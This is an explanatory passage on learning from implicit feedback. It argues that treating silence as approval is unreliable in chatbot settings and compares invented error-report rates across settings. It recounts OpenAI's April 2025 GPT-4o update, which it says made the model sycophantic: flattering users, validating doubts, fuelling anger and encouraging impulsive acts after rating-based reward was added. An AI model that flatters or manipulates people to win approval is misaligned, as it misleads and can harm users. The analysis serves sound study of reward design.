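The data contains 790 thumbs-up and 400 thumbs-down, so the designer gives each thumbs-down about twice the weight to make the totals equal. Plain answers now have more than twice as much weight against them as for them, while flattering answers still have more for them than against. Reweighting can't reverse this ranking, because it multiplies every thumbs-down by the same number. As in the earlier coffee example, most of the approval for the better-liked option was silent.

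Counting silence as approval would help in this example, because users say nothing after most of the answers they like, and more of those answers are plain ones. But it would also count nine out of ten disliked answers as approved. The method in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* can treat a user moving on as a positive sign, so it runs a similar risk when users move on because they have given up.

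An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows the danger of relying on the approval that users do express. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Before the release, the small number of users who tried the model had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had felt that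 its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users.

OpenAI blamed the ratings only in part, and did not publish how often users rated different kinds of answer. The case therefore doesn't show whether users who gave no rating would have judged the model differently from those who did.

### How far silence can be trusted in each setting

The three settings differ mainly in how likely a mistake is to produce a reaction. Suppose that an attentive supervisor takes over after 95% of mistakes and 2% of right actions. The brain-signal detector, as in the first example, reports an error after 70% of mistakes and 30% of right actions. Chatbot users complain about 10% of bad answers and 1% of good ones. These invented rates show how much the meaning of silence can vary between settings.

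| Who or what reports errors | Share of silences after right actions, if the learner is right 80% of the time | Same, if it is right 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive supervisor | 99% | 87% |
| Supervisor who watches half the time | 88% | 39% |
| Brain-signal detector | 90% | 44% |
| Chatbot users | 81% | 27% |

An attentive supervisor's silence is strong evidence that the learner acted correctly, even when the learner is still bad at the task. A chatbot user's silence adds very little, raising the estimated chance that a response was correct only from 80% to 81%, or from 25% to 27%. A program that treats this silence as approval is therefore relying mostly on its responses already being good.

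Even in the most trustworthy of the three settings, silence does not always mean approval. Early in training, most silences from the supervisor who watches half the time would follow mistakes. Supervisors also tend to judge whole stretches of behaviour, so even an attentive supervisor's silence signals approval of the whole attempt more reliably than of any single step.

Physical danger makes takeovers informative because a person who ignores a bad mistake faces the consequences. Where mistakes are harmless or hard to see, a supervisor's silence is weaker evidence that the agent acted correctly, more like the silence of a chatbot user. Designers of such systems could measure how reliably a person's silence indicates correct behaviour by inserting a few known mistakes in a safe simulation and counting how many the person catches.
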